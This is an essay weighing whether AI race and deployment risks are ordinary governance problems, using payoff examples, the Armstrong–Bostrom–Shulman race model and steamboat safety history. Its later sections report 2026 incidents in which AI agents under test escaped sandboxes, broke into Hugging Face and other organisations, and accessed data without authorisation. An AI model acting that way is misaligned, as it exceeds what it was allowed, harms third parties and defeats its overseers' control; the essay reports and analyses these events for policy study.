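# Are AI Race and Deployment Risks Ordinary Governance Problems?

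## The objection and the risks it answers

Race and deployment risks arise when organisations that build and use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compete with one another, rush releases or escape effective oversight. They differ from misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user. A company could know how to control a system and still skip safety tests because a rival is about to launch. People who worry about these risks therefore think even controllable AI could lead to catastrophe. They focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and on frontier developers, the few companies that train them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

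The objection is that societies have met this problem before. Competition pushed safety down in many older industries, and societies responded with ordinary governance, meaning markets, liability, insurance, regulation, supervision and treaties. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the objection its best-developed form in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay calls arms races "an old problem".

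Electricity and the internet are "normal" technologies in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because they changed society greatly but slowly. Researchers invented methods, companies turned them into products, people began to use the products, and organisations gradually rebuilt themselves around them. Electric power took about forty years to show up in productivity figures. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey, now more than two years old, in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use filled only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. On their account, harm comes when somebody puts a system to use, so slow adoption gives regulators time. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, notes that the slow timetable depends partly on policy choices they want society to make, so it is partly a recommendation and partly a forecast.

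### The argument in premises

Narayanan and Kapoor write in ordinary prose, but their argument about races reduces to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts safety because the others do, has a known cause. Firms shift the cost of poor safety onto customers, workers and bystanders. Economists call such a cost an externality: it falls on people other than those who cause it.
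2. Known instruments correct that cause by making firms bear the cost. They include standards, audits and inspections, liability for harm, and labels or certificates that let buyers judge safety for themselves.
3. AI does not differ from earlier hazards in the respects that make those instruments work.
4. So ordinary regulation, mostly sector by sector, can deal with AI races, and no extraordinary intervention is needed.

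A long record, from meatpacking and mining to early aviation, supports the claims about cause and cure. The argument depends most on the claim that AI does not differ, and the evidence for that is thinner. Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as a test case. Waymo, which reportedly deployed cautiously, leads the market. Cruise moved faster, had worse safety outcomes and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after earning a reputation for laxity. They believe that safety caused the difference in success. They may well be right, but the evidence comes from a handful of companies in one industry, where everyone can see a crash and trace it to a manufacturer.

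Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample to their own argument. Competition from TikTok pushed other platforms to rely more on recommendation algorithms, regulators moved slowly, and researchers still dispute which harms the algorithms cause. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some AI applications to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, which concedes that governance instruments will work for some AI products and struggle with others. Frontier models are hard to place in either group, because a hospital, a bank and a criminal can all use the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that regulators should mostly govern how models are used, rather than the models themselves.

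A race can also run for years before any regulator adopts an instrument that would work. People who share the objection disagree about how much that delay matters, and they hold three distinct versions of the objection.

### Three versions and who holds them

In its most confident version, the objection is that existing law and markets suffice. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's AI agents hacked in July 2026. In a Politico interview quoted in Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026), he said that the legal system for cyberattacks is "already working well today" and that the task was probably to enforce and adapt it. His view carries some weight because his company was the victim. But he was talking about hacking law, and with hedges. Townhall, a conservative outlet, stretched his remark into a case against AI rules in general. *Law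 Proofing the Future*, a 2026 law review article, makes a scholarly argument for the position, disputing the common belief that fast technological change requires equally fast lawmaking.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds a view close to this version of the objection. He blames incidents like the Hugging Face attack on "leaky" sandboxes (the sealed environments in which developers run agents) and calls them "totally preventable", as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. That explanation does not address what would make companies build better sandboxes. He told *Wired* that AI used in industry must already obey that industry's rules and that regulating research and development makes no sense, according to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*. He has also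 warned of "regulatory capture", in which rules end up protecting the large firms they were meant to restrain, as The Decoder reported in *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes state rules on AI model development much more firmly than he opposes new rules in general. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, cite him as a libertarian who would limit government to enforcing existing laws and encouraging self-regulation. Much of his testimony to a House subcommittee for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* fits that description. Thierer (2025) said that every state already has generally applicable laws that reach real-world harms from AI. But he also allowed for new federal transparency requirements or tailored liability rules, and he wanted a federal body, the Center for AI Standards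 and Innovation, to oversee the safety of frontier models.

That brings him near the second version, on which AI needs new rules of a familiar kind. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University holds that view outright. Ramzanali (2025), in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, divides AI into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and recommends tools that legislators once used on railways, such as bans on discriminatory pricing and, if necessary, the forced separation of businesses. These tools address market power, so they bear only indirectly on catastrophe. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, go further and ask Congress for a new expert agency. They reject the view that existing law is sufficient, arguing that the government keeps stretching statutes written for other industries and that each stretch makes the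 next one harder.

Legislators have already written rules of this sort. California, New York and Illinois have based their frontier-AI laws on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a developer's own published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. In Congress, the proposed Frontier Act would add independent evaluation, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026). Even the libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues for light-touch legislation that addresses "core concerns".

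The third version is more pessimistic about government but leads to much the same policy. Its proponents say ordinary governance works badly but extraordinary measures would be worse. Narayanan and Kapoor took this position in a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They concede that the United States is not good at normal policymaking after decades of accumulating veto points and procedure, but they would still rather repair the process than go around it. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute thinks that rules "rarely work as intended" and that those written in a panic are worse; Instapundit reposted the passage as *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*. Pethokoukis says AI developers warrant "normal" treatment on the condition that super-advanced AI is not on the horizon.

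Different evidence would weaken each version. A serious harm that no existing law covers, or that no firm can pay for, counts against the belief that current law is enough. Repeated failure to pass or enforce new rules counts against relying on them. The comparative claim is the hardest to refute because its supporters already accept that ordinary governance often fails, so a critic has to show that those failures would do more harm than emergency powers would.

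### What Narayanan and Kapoor set aside

*AI as Normal Technology* excludes military AI because, Narayanan and Kapoor say, it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. Their reassurance about rivalry between countries therefore covers civilian accidents, where they compare AI to nuclear power, whose harms are mostly local. It leaves out military competition, which alarms many people most.

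They also worry more about races to deploy AI applications than about races to develop AI methods, because they think both the benefits and the risks come from deployment. The Hugging Face attack is hard to reconcile with this view. By LeCun's account, the agents were meant to stay inside sandboxes, so the damage did not depend on customers adopting anything. He may be right that the cause was bad engineering, and ordinary governance tools exist to correct careless firms. But slow adoption gives no protection against harm that arises this way.

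Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that safety regulation might be harder for AI if adoption is so fast that regulators cannot intervene until it is too late. As of April 2025, they had not seen adoption that fast in consequential tasks, but they said the rate should be monitored. They make another exception for a company so powerful that its eventual bankruptcy could take civilisation down with it. They consider that concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident itself, and they propose decentralisation and resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

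The last reservation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor said they did not expect this to produce superintelligence, because the bottlenecks lie outside the system's technical design. In a footnote, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if self-improvement arrives. Narayanan repeated the condition in a July 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he called the framework correct "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs.

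### Extraordinary intervention and Thompson's disagreement

The May 2026 essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised the original essay as among the wisest writing on AI. He accepted its economic case, noting that growth was average, unemployment was below five per cent, and even radiologists' employment and wages were rising. Then he asked what would follow if it were wrong. He pointed out that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he argues that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" government action, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous.

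Thompson did not define the word, so Narayanan and Kapoor did. They treat extraordinary intervention as a matter of degree, with three criteria:

- It is precautionary. It restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate, before anyone has shown the harm.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible. The burden of a limit on what AI companies may release falls on the toolmakers, and not on the attackers who misuse the tools, and it can cost law-abiding customers their access.
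- It bypasses normal lawmaking and relies on unilateral authority, such as emergency declarations or executive orders.

A measure need not meet all three, but the more it meets, the stronger the justification it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor rate American export controls on chips as modest. The most extreme measures they describe are licensing regimes that would let governments decide which models companies may release, and restrictions on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

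The criteria are useful, partly because they cut across political labels. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is precautionary and would burden developers who have harmed nobody. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) condemns it as authoritarian, but it would go through Congress like any other bill. Medicines law is also precautionary, since a company must prove its drug before selling it, and hardly anyone calls that an emergency power. A measure can therefore meet one criterion and still be ordinary, and the argument over AI is often about how many criteria a proposal can meet before it stops being ordinary.

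Narayanan and Kapoor argue against Thompson that people who call for extraordinary measures should say where they would stop, or the demands will grow with each new model. They also argue that restrictions gain little time, because open-weight models trail the most capable closed ones by only months. They add that defenders have long had free software that finds security flaws on a scale no human can match, and that they adapted to it without emergency controls.

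If dangerous capabilities spread within months, a legislature that needs years to act will also be too late. Narayanan and Kapoor note that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on governments investing early in resilience, which they say governments have mostly not done. Thompson's remedy remains vague, but slow economic adoption does not address the danger he describes.

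### Speed, opacity and stakes

The question of whether AI differs from earlier hazards in the ways that matter is too broad to settle all at once. It becomes manageable when split into three tests that apply separately to each governance instrument.

The test of speed is whether a court case, an inspection or a statute can take effect in less time than a new capability takes to cause serious damage.

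Opacity matters because courts, insurers, inspectors and customers can penalise only the carelessness they can detect and trace to a firm. That depends on whether outsiders can judge a model's dangers before its release and establish afterwards who caused a harm. They can usually establish who caused a car crash, but often not who caused a harm linked to a social media feed.

The stakes are the size of the worst plausible loss compared with what a firm could pay and what a society could recover from. Policies that rely on learning from failures or collecting damages afterward work only if losses stay within those limits.

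## How competition lowers safety and how common rules have stopped it

The claim that rules end safety races rests on a simple mechanism. Suppose two firms share a market worth 100, and taking proper care costs a firm 20. If both take care, each earns 30, which is half the market less the cost of care. If only one takes care, the careless firm launches sooner and takes 80 of the market. Its product causes accidents, but it pays only 25 of what they cost, and customers and bystanders bear the rest, so it earns 55. The careful firm keeps 20 of the market, spends all of it on care and earns nothing. If both are careless, each earns 25, which is half the market less the 25 it pays for accidents.

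| What the firms do | Earnings with no fine | Earnings with an expected fine of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 30 each | 30 each |
| One is careless | 55 for the careless firm, 0 for the careful one | 25 for the careless firm, 0 for the careful one |
| Both are careless | 25 each | a loss of 5 each |

Without a fine, a careless firm earns more than a careful one whatever its rival does. It earns 55 instead of 30 against a careful rival, and 25 instead of nothing against a careless one. Both firms therefore end up careless and earn 25 each, although both would prefer the 30 they would earn if both were careful. Even managers who value safety have to choose between cutting it and losing the market.

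In both comparisons, a firm earns 25 more by being careless, so an expected fine above 25 makes care the better choice for both firms. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so if inspectors catch only one careless firm in four, the fine has to exceed 100, the value of the whole market. With an expected fine of 10, both firms stay careless and each is 10 poorer. If an expected fine above 25 applies to only one firm, that firm takes care and loses the market to its rival, earning nothing while the rival earns 55.

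A rule that works leaves both firms better off, with 30 each instead of 25. A company can therefore sincerely ask for regulation out of self-interest.

### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models how the danger of an AI race changes with the number of teams and what they know about each other. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

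A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. Lowering safety also raises the risk of disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which each of *n* teams does with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) exceeds 1, teams choose total safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

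With μ and *e* both set to 1, this gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity, *e*, removes the danger for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more and skimping on safety gives a team less of an advantage.

Disaster is more likely when teams know how capable they are. With two fully hostile teams in the same example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leader knows how far ahead it is and keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a fully hostile rival chooses a safety level of 0.2 and so runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

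Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both patterns. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, the race can be safer if every team's strength is public than if each team knows only its own. When teams know only their own strength and skill counts for a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is rarely weak when many teams compete.

The model describes one race for one prize, with no regulator and no chance to learn along the way. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. According to the literature survey in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. They found that the firms race perpetually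 when the risk is low but not when it is high, and that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This last result is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that rivals are safer not knowing each other's capabilities, because that finding applies to rivals who cannot make agreements. Rivals who have agreed to slow down need to see that the others are doing so.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some experimental evidence. In a race among human participants, falling behind led to unsafe development. People playing an idealised game have much less to lose than a company does, so the result supports the mechanism without measuring its strength in the AI industry.

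In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked why drug companies do not race to the bottom. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they credited regulation, liability and customers. But they thought these forces were weaker in AI, because customers cannot judge a model's safety, developers and regulators cannot measure it well, and much of the harm falls on third parties.

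Askell and colleagues also listed what helps rivals cooperate without a regulator: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that cheats alone, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. The two firms in the example are badly placed to cooperate, because each gains only 5 when both are careful, gives up 25 by being careful when the other is not, and gains 25 by cheating on a careful rival. The three researchers proposed correcting misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies for meeting ethical and safety standards. Rewards change the payoffs directly, much as a fine does, while the other remedies work mostly through trust.

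Their argument assumes that arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they noted research suggesting that late entrants often do better. They also thought that if AI progress came in sudden leaps, market reactions and lawsuits would do little to prevent harm, because both take effect afterward.

### Steamboats, 1816 to 1860

Narayanan and Kapoor list the American steamboat industry among the races that regulation ended. Economists have reconstructed both how far people travelled by steamboat and how many died, so this claim can be checked. The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat came in 1816, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The following year, a panel set up by Philadelphia's city council recommended locked safety valves and boiler tests, but the state legislature ignored the advice. Alabama passed an inspection law in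 1826 and other states followed, but state laws could not cover boats that travelled between states, as most did. One historian estimates that explosions killed some 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848.

Nobody properly understood why boilers burst. After an explosion killed about sixty people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury sent out investigators, but steamboat owners refused to help them. The government then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to run experiments. In 1836 its researchers reported, among other findings, that a slow build-up of pressure could burst a boiler as surely as a sudden one. Congress did not act until after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people.

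*Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) explains why the Act that followed failed. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, who collected five dollars from the owner for each inspection and had no standard to apply. Since boats passed through many districts, captains could pick the most lenient inspector, and inspectors competed for the fees. Mashaw calls this a "regulatory race to the bottom". Prosecutors brought only eighteen cases in the Act's first decade. Nine ended in convictions, and in six of those the authorities later remitted some or all of the penalty. Injured passengers seldom sued, partly because the typical owner could not pay for the harm.

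The 1852 Act fixed most of these defects. Its inspectors worked for a federal service and tested every boiler each year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could license engineers and pilots and order changes at any time. Boats had to carry a safety valve in a locked case so crews could not tamper with it. Most importantly for owners' incentives, the U.S. Congress barred officials from issuing papers to any passenger steamboat that did not comply, so even an owner who could not pay a fine could lose the right to sail.

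*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compares steamboat explosion rates before and after the 1838 and 1852 Acts on the western rivers, where most explosions occurred. It measures explosions per million miles travelled by passengers and crew, allowing for the age of the boats, crowding and the general trend. The 1838 Act had no detectable effect. After the 1852 Act, the explosion rate from 1853 to 1860 averaged a little over a third of what the earlier trend predicted.

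Langlois and colleagues also found that explosions had already fallen from 0.080 per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.006 in 1851, before any effective law existed, which complicates the case for regulation. Better pumps and gauges explain part of the fall, and they suggest that federal research on boilers may have mattered more than the rules did. Their paper is a first draft with only eight years of data after the law, and a single disaster can change the death rate a great deal. Deaths per mile in 1859 were almost back to their 1844 level. Some popular figures are less reliable. *Steamboat Act of 1852* attributes more than 700 deaths to seven explosions in the eight months before the law, but the rates in Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of that year.

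Competition's role in the explosions is also uncertain. Boats kept their steam up at the dock to save time, which was dangerous because the pumps that fed the boilers stopped when the engine did. Owners hired poorly trained engineers, and licensing may have freed them from having to compete on cheap labour. But Langlois and colleagues consider it debatable whether the famous races between captains caused explosions, and much of the danger came from ignorance. The steamboat record is therefore stronger evidence that well-designed rules improve safety than that they end competitive races.

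### Meatpacking and aviation

Meatpackers and aircraft makers had a stronger commercial reason to want rules, since nervous customers could refuse to buy. European governments began restricting American pork around 1880 for fear of disease, and Congress introduced federal inspection in 1891, mainly to protect exports. Congress acted for American consumers only in 1906, when it passed the Meat Inspection Act within months of the outcry over Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*. The large packers fought over its terms, but a government stamp reassured their buyers, and they persuaded Congress to pay the inspectors from public funds. Under the act, inspectors examined animals before and after slaughter in plants that sold across state lines. The effect on health is hard to measure, because people who fell ill could rarely trace the cause to one packer.

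Aviation industry leaders themselves lobbied for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, because they believed the public would not fly in large numbers without federal safety rules. Under the act, passed 23 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight, the Department of Commerce began to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate crashes. Flying became much safer over the following decades, but as with boilers, the law deserves only part of the credit, because engines, airframes and navigation also improved.

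### What a rule needs and whether frontier AI supplies it

The worked example and the history both suggest that a common rule stops a race if it covers every serious competitor, outsiders can see breaches, the penalty outweighs the gain from cheating, and the harm that occurs before the rule takes effect is survivable.

Frontier AI partly meets the condition on coverage. A few American companies lead the field, and Congress could bind them all with one statute, as it did the steamboats. The statute would not cover foreign competitors, though, and Askell and colleagues warned that AI companies can relocate fairly easily. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that developers willing to abandon safety may win the race, and cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on human-level general AI in 37 countries. Most of those programmes were surely far from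 the frontier, so the count exaggerates the difficulty. But one capable developer outside the rule is enough to recreate the case in which the careful firm earns nothing.

Visibility is a bigger problem. An inspector could find out in an afternoon whether a boiler held at one and a half times its working pressure. In 2019 Askell and colleagues called the ability to measure the harm to expect from a given AI system "extremely limited". Developers and governments have run many more tests since, but no test of a frontier model gives as much assurance as the boiler test did. The Hugging Face break-in came to light after the agents had escaped, and outsiders would have had little chance of noticing an equally careless test that ended without an escape. Regulators also need to know what careful practice consists of. Learning this for boilers took six years of experiments, and the findings reached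 a wide readership only in 1849, when the government printed a report that summarised them.

If a company expects an enormous reward for being first, it may gain more by cutting safety than it would lose to any fine a legislature is likely to set, especially if it is unlikely to be caught. The 1852 Act avoided this problem by withholding permission to sail. The equivalent for AI would be a power to withhold permission to release a model, but Narayanan and Kapoor place licensing of that kind among the most extreme interventions on their list. So they resist for AI the feature that seems to have made their own historical example work. They could reply that a steamboat inspector had a reliable test and an AI inspector does not, and that a licence granted on a bad test restricts everybody without protecting anyone. That is a fair reply, but in making it they would concede that the steamboat remedy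 is not yet available for AI.

Exploding boilers killed more than three thousand people in the United States, and the country took 35 years to get from Philadelphia's first proposals to a law that worked. It could survive those losses while it learned. The same remedy may not work for a technology whose worst accident could be too large to recover from, or whose capabilities change within months.

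### Developers who ask for a common pace

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted the means to slow development if it ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

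The signatories described their situation much as Askell and colleagues had seven years earlier. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace development. Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, returned to the theme in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

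A leading AI developer can slow down alone, at least briefly. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its own training, which it did without waiting for its rivals. But the pause followed a public embarrassment, and a short pause sets a company back much less than a permanently slower pace. The obstacles to a lasting slowdown are large. Axios points out that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and that companies and officials fear losing the lead to China.

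Developers may also ask for rules because rules can drive out smaller competitors. LeCun's warning about regulatory capture is most relevant when market leaders are the ones asking. Suppose a newcomer whose share of the market is worth 15 joins the two firms in the earlier example. If care costs 20 whatever a firm's size, the newcomer has to leave, and the incumbents divide its customers. An honest safety rule can have this effect, and a rule that incumbents designed for that purpose could be worded identically.

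In most of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues examined, fewer teams meant less danger, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result on fragmentation also supports this. A rule that reduced the number of AI companies could therefore make AI safer and the remaining companies richer, so theory cannot show whether a company supports the rule for safety or for profit. That incumbents would profit is only weak evidence against a rule, and their sincerity is only weak evidence for it.

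A common pace raises a competition problem that a common safety standard mostly avoids. Askell and colleagues stressed that companies can keep to a shared level of safety and still compete in research. An agreement about how fast to improve a product is much closer to the collusion that antitrust law exists to prevent, since customers normally benefit when rivals hurry. This is a good reason for a government, rather than the companies, to set any common pace, and the July letter was addressed to the government.

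East-coast steamboat owners tended to oppose the 1852 Act, and its opponents in Congress spoke of private property and individual liberty. Western owners wanted a new inspection system and got one that the government paid for. Owners also pushed for the licensing of engineers, which may have spared them some of the cost of training and selecting engineers. At the owners' urging, Congress removed the 1838 provision that treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence. Explosions still fell sharply, so the owners' self-interest did not spoil the rule. But anyone assessing what AI developers ask for should check which existing duties they want Congress to remove in exchange.

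## Whether customers and investors punish careless developers

Legislation takes years, but customers can leave a company as soon as they lose confidence in it. If enough of them leave careless companies, carelessness stops paying before any legislature acts. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this mechanism, reputation, for part of their case. It has four steps, and each works only under certain conditions:

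1. Harm occurs. Outsiders have to notice it, and it has to be small enough that there is still a market to react.
2. People trace the harm to one company's product. That takes evidence that rules out other causes.
3. Buyers leave, or a licensing body withdraws permission to operate. Buyers need a reason to care and another supplier to go to, and a licensing body needs the legal power.
4. The company loses more than it saved by skimping on safety. Its managers have to expect this in advance, because a surprise cannot have changed their earlier decisions.

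Each uncertainty further lowers the chance that a careless company is punished. Suppose outsiders notice half of all harms, trace half of those to the company responsible, and react to half of the ones they trace. The company is then punished for one harm in eight. In the earlier example of two rival firms, a firm gained 25 by carelessness, so the penalty would have to exceed 200, twice the value of the whole market, to deter it.

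### Self-driving cars and social media

Self-driving cars meet these conditions unusually well, because crashes are easy to see and trace, and a state can take away the operator's permit. In October 2023, a human driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, and the robotaxi dragged her along the street. About three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country. Cruise's owner, General Motors, ended funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition.

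One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The state suspended Uber's testing, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

Customers did little to punish Uber or Cruise. Uber's car was a test vehicle, and Cruise lost its California permits before its riders had much time to leave. Both victims were bystanders. In each case a public authority acted first, and the owner gave up on the business more than a year later. Narayanan and Kapoor call regulation's role "small but helpful", but they also say that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. The dates fit the second statement better. Waymo's lead is therefore good evidence that safer companies do better where a regulator can stop an unsafe one from operating, but weaker evidence that riders choose the safer car.

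Tesla is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. Critics have often accused the company of using its customers as beta testers, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that it remained to be seen how much this attitude would hurt it. Tesla opened a paid robotaxi service in Texas that June. In August, a Florida jury ordered it to pay more than $200 million over a fatal crash, a large penalty that came from a court rather than from customers or investors.

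Social media, Narayanan and Kapoor's own counterexample, fails at the second step because a teenager's depression has many possible causes, which makes it hard to blame on a platform. Users would also find it hard to leave because their friends are on the same platform, and most of the revenue comes from advertisers, who aren't harmed. In a 2026 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Narayanan said that research and policy took well over a decade to catch up with the effects of social media. Similarly, in the early decades of cars, few people thought manufacturers were responsible for safety, so the public had to learn to blame them before they faced pressure to make cars safer.

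### The break-ins of 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, several hundred of them joined the attack, and they were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigators believe they were looking for solutions to the test. The agents reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face reported no impact on other models or datasets that its customers use.

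Anthropic and Google then disclosed unauthorised access during their own cybersecurity tests, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and alleges that its models also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on the allegations.

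Encouragingly, these incidents were easier to attribute than the harms of social media. Once somebody noticed an intrusion, people could work out whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged on 21 July that its agents had carried out the attack.

Noticing was much harder. Some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models entered never realised it, according to PYMNTS, a payments-industry news outlet. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose. Bonta alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told his investigators of more than 80. Most of those may have been minor, and the figure is not a count of successful attacks. Still, the allegation resembles California's complaint against Cruise, although Cruise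 had a permit it could lose and OpenAI needed none to run its tests.

Buyers also had little direct reason to react. The agents escaped during tests of models, one of which OpenAI had not released, and harmed other organisations. Someone who used ChatGPT to draft letters got the same service in July as in June. Some business customers might still have concluded that a company careless with its own tests would be careless with its product, and revenue is the best available evidence of how many did.

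### Sales after the incidents

OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 per cent to $10 billion in the July to September quarter, which included the attack. The figure comes from one unnamed person in a Bloomberg report, published as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). ChatGPT's paying customers also increased slightly, to about 100 million, according to press accounts of an investor presentation cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). By then, several states were suing OpenAI over alleged harm to its customers, and at least eight had sued by mid-November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Florida accuses the company of concealing serious risks to the public, including children, according to the state Attorney General's Office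 in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT.

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 per cent in the same quarter, to roughly $17 billion. OpenAI grew at least as fast despite much worse publicity, though the comparison is rough because the two companies calculate revenue differently. Anthropic's growth had slowed from above 140 per cent in the previous quarter, but this is weak evidence of punishment, since hardly any company can more than double its sales every three months for long.

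The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports a figure from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. For every $100 that customers had spent with Anthropic a year earlier, the same customers were spending about $900 by September 2026, even after accounting for those who cut back or quit. There cannot have been a mass departure, but ninefold growth over a year could hide the loss of a few per cent of customers after July.

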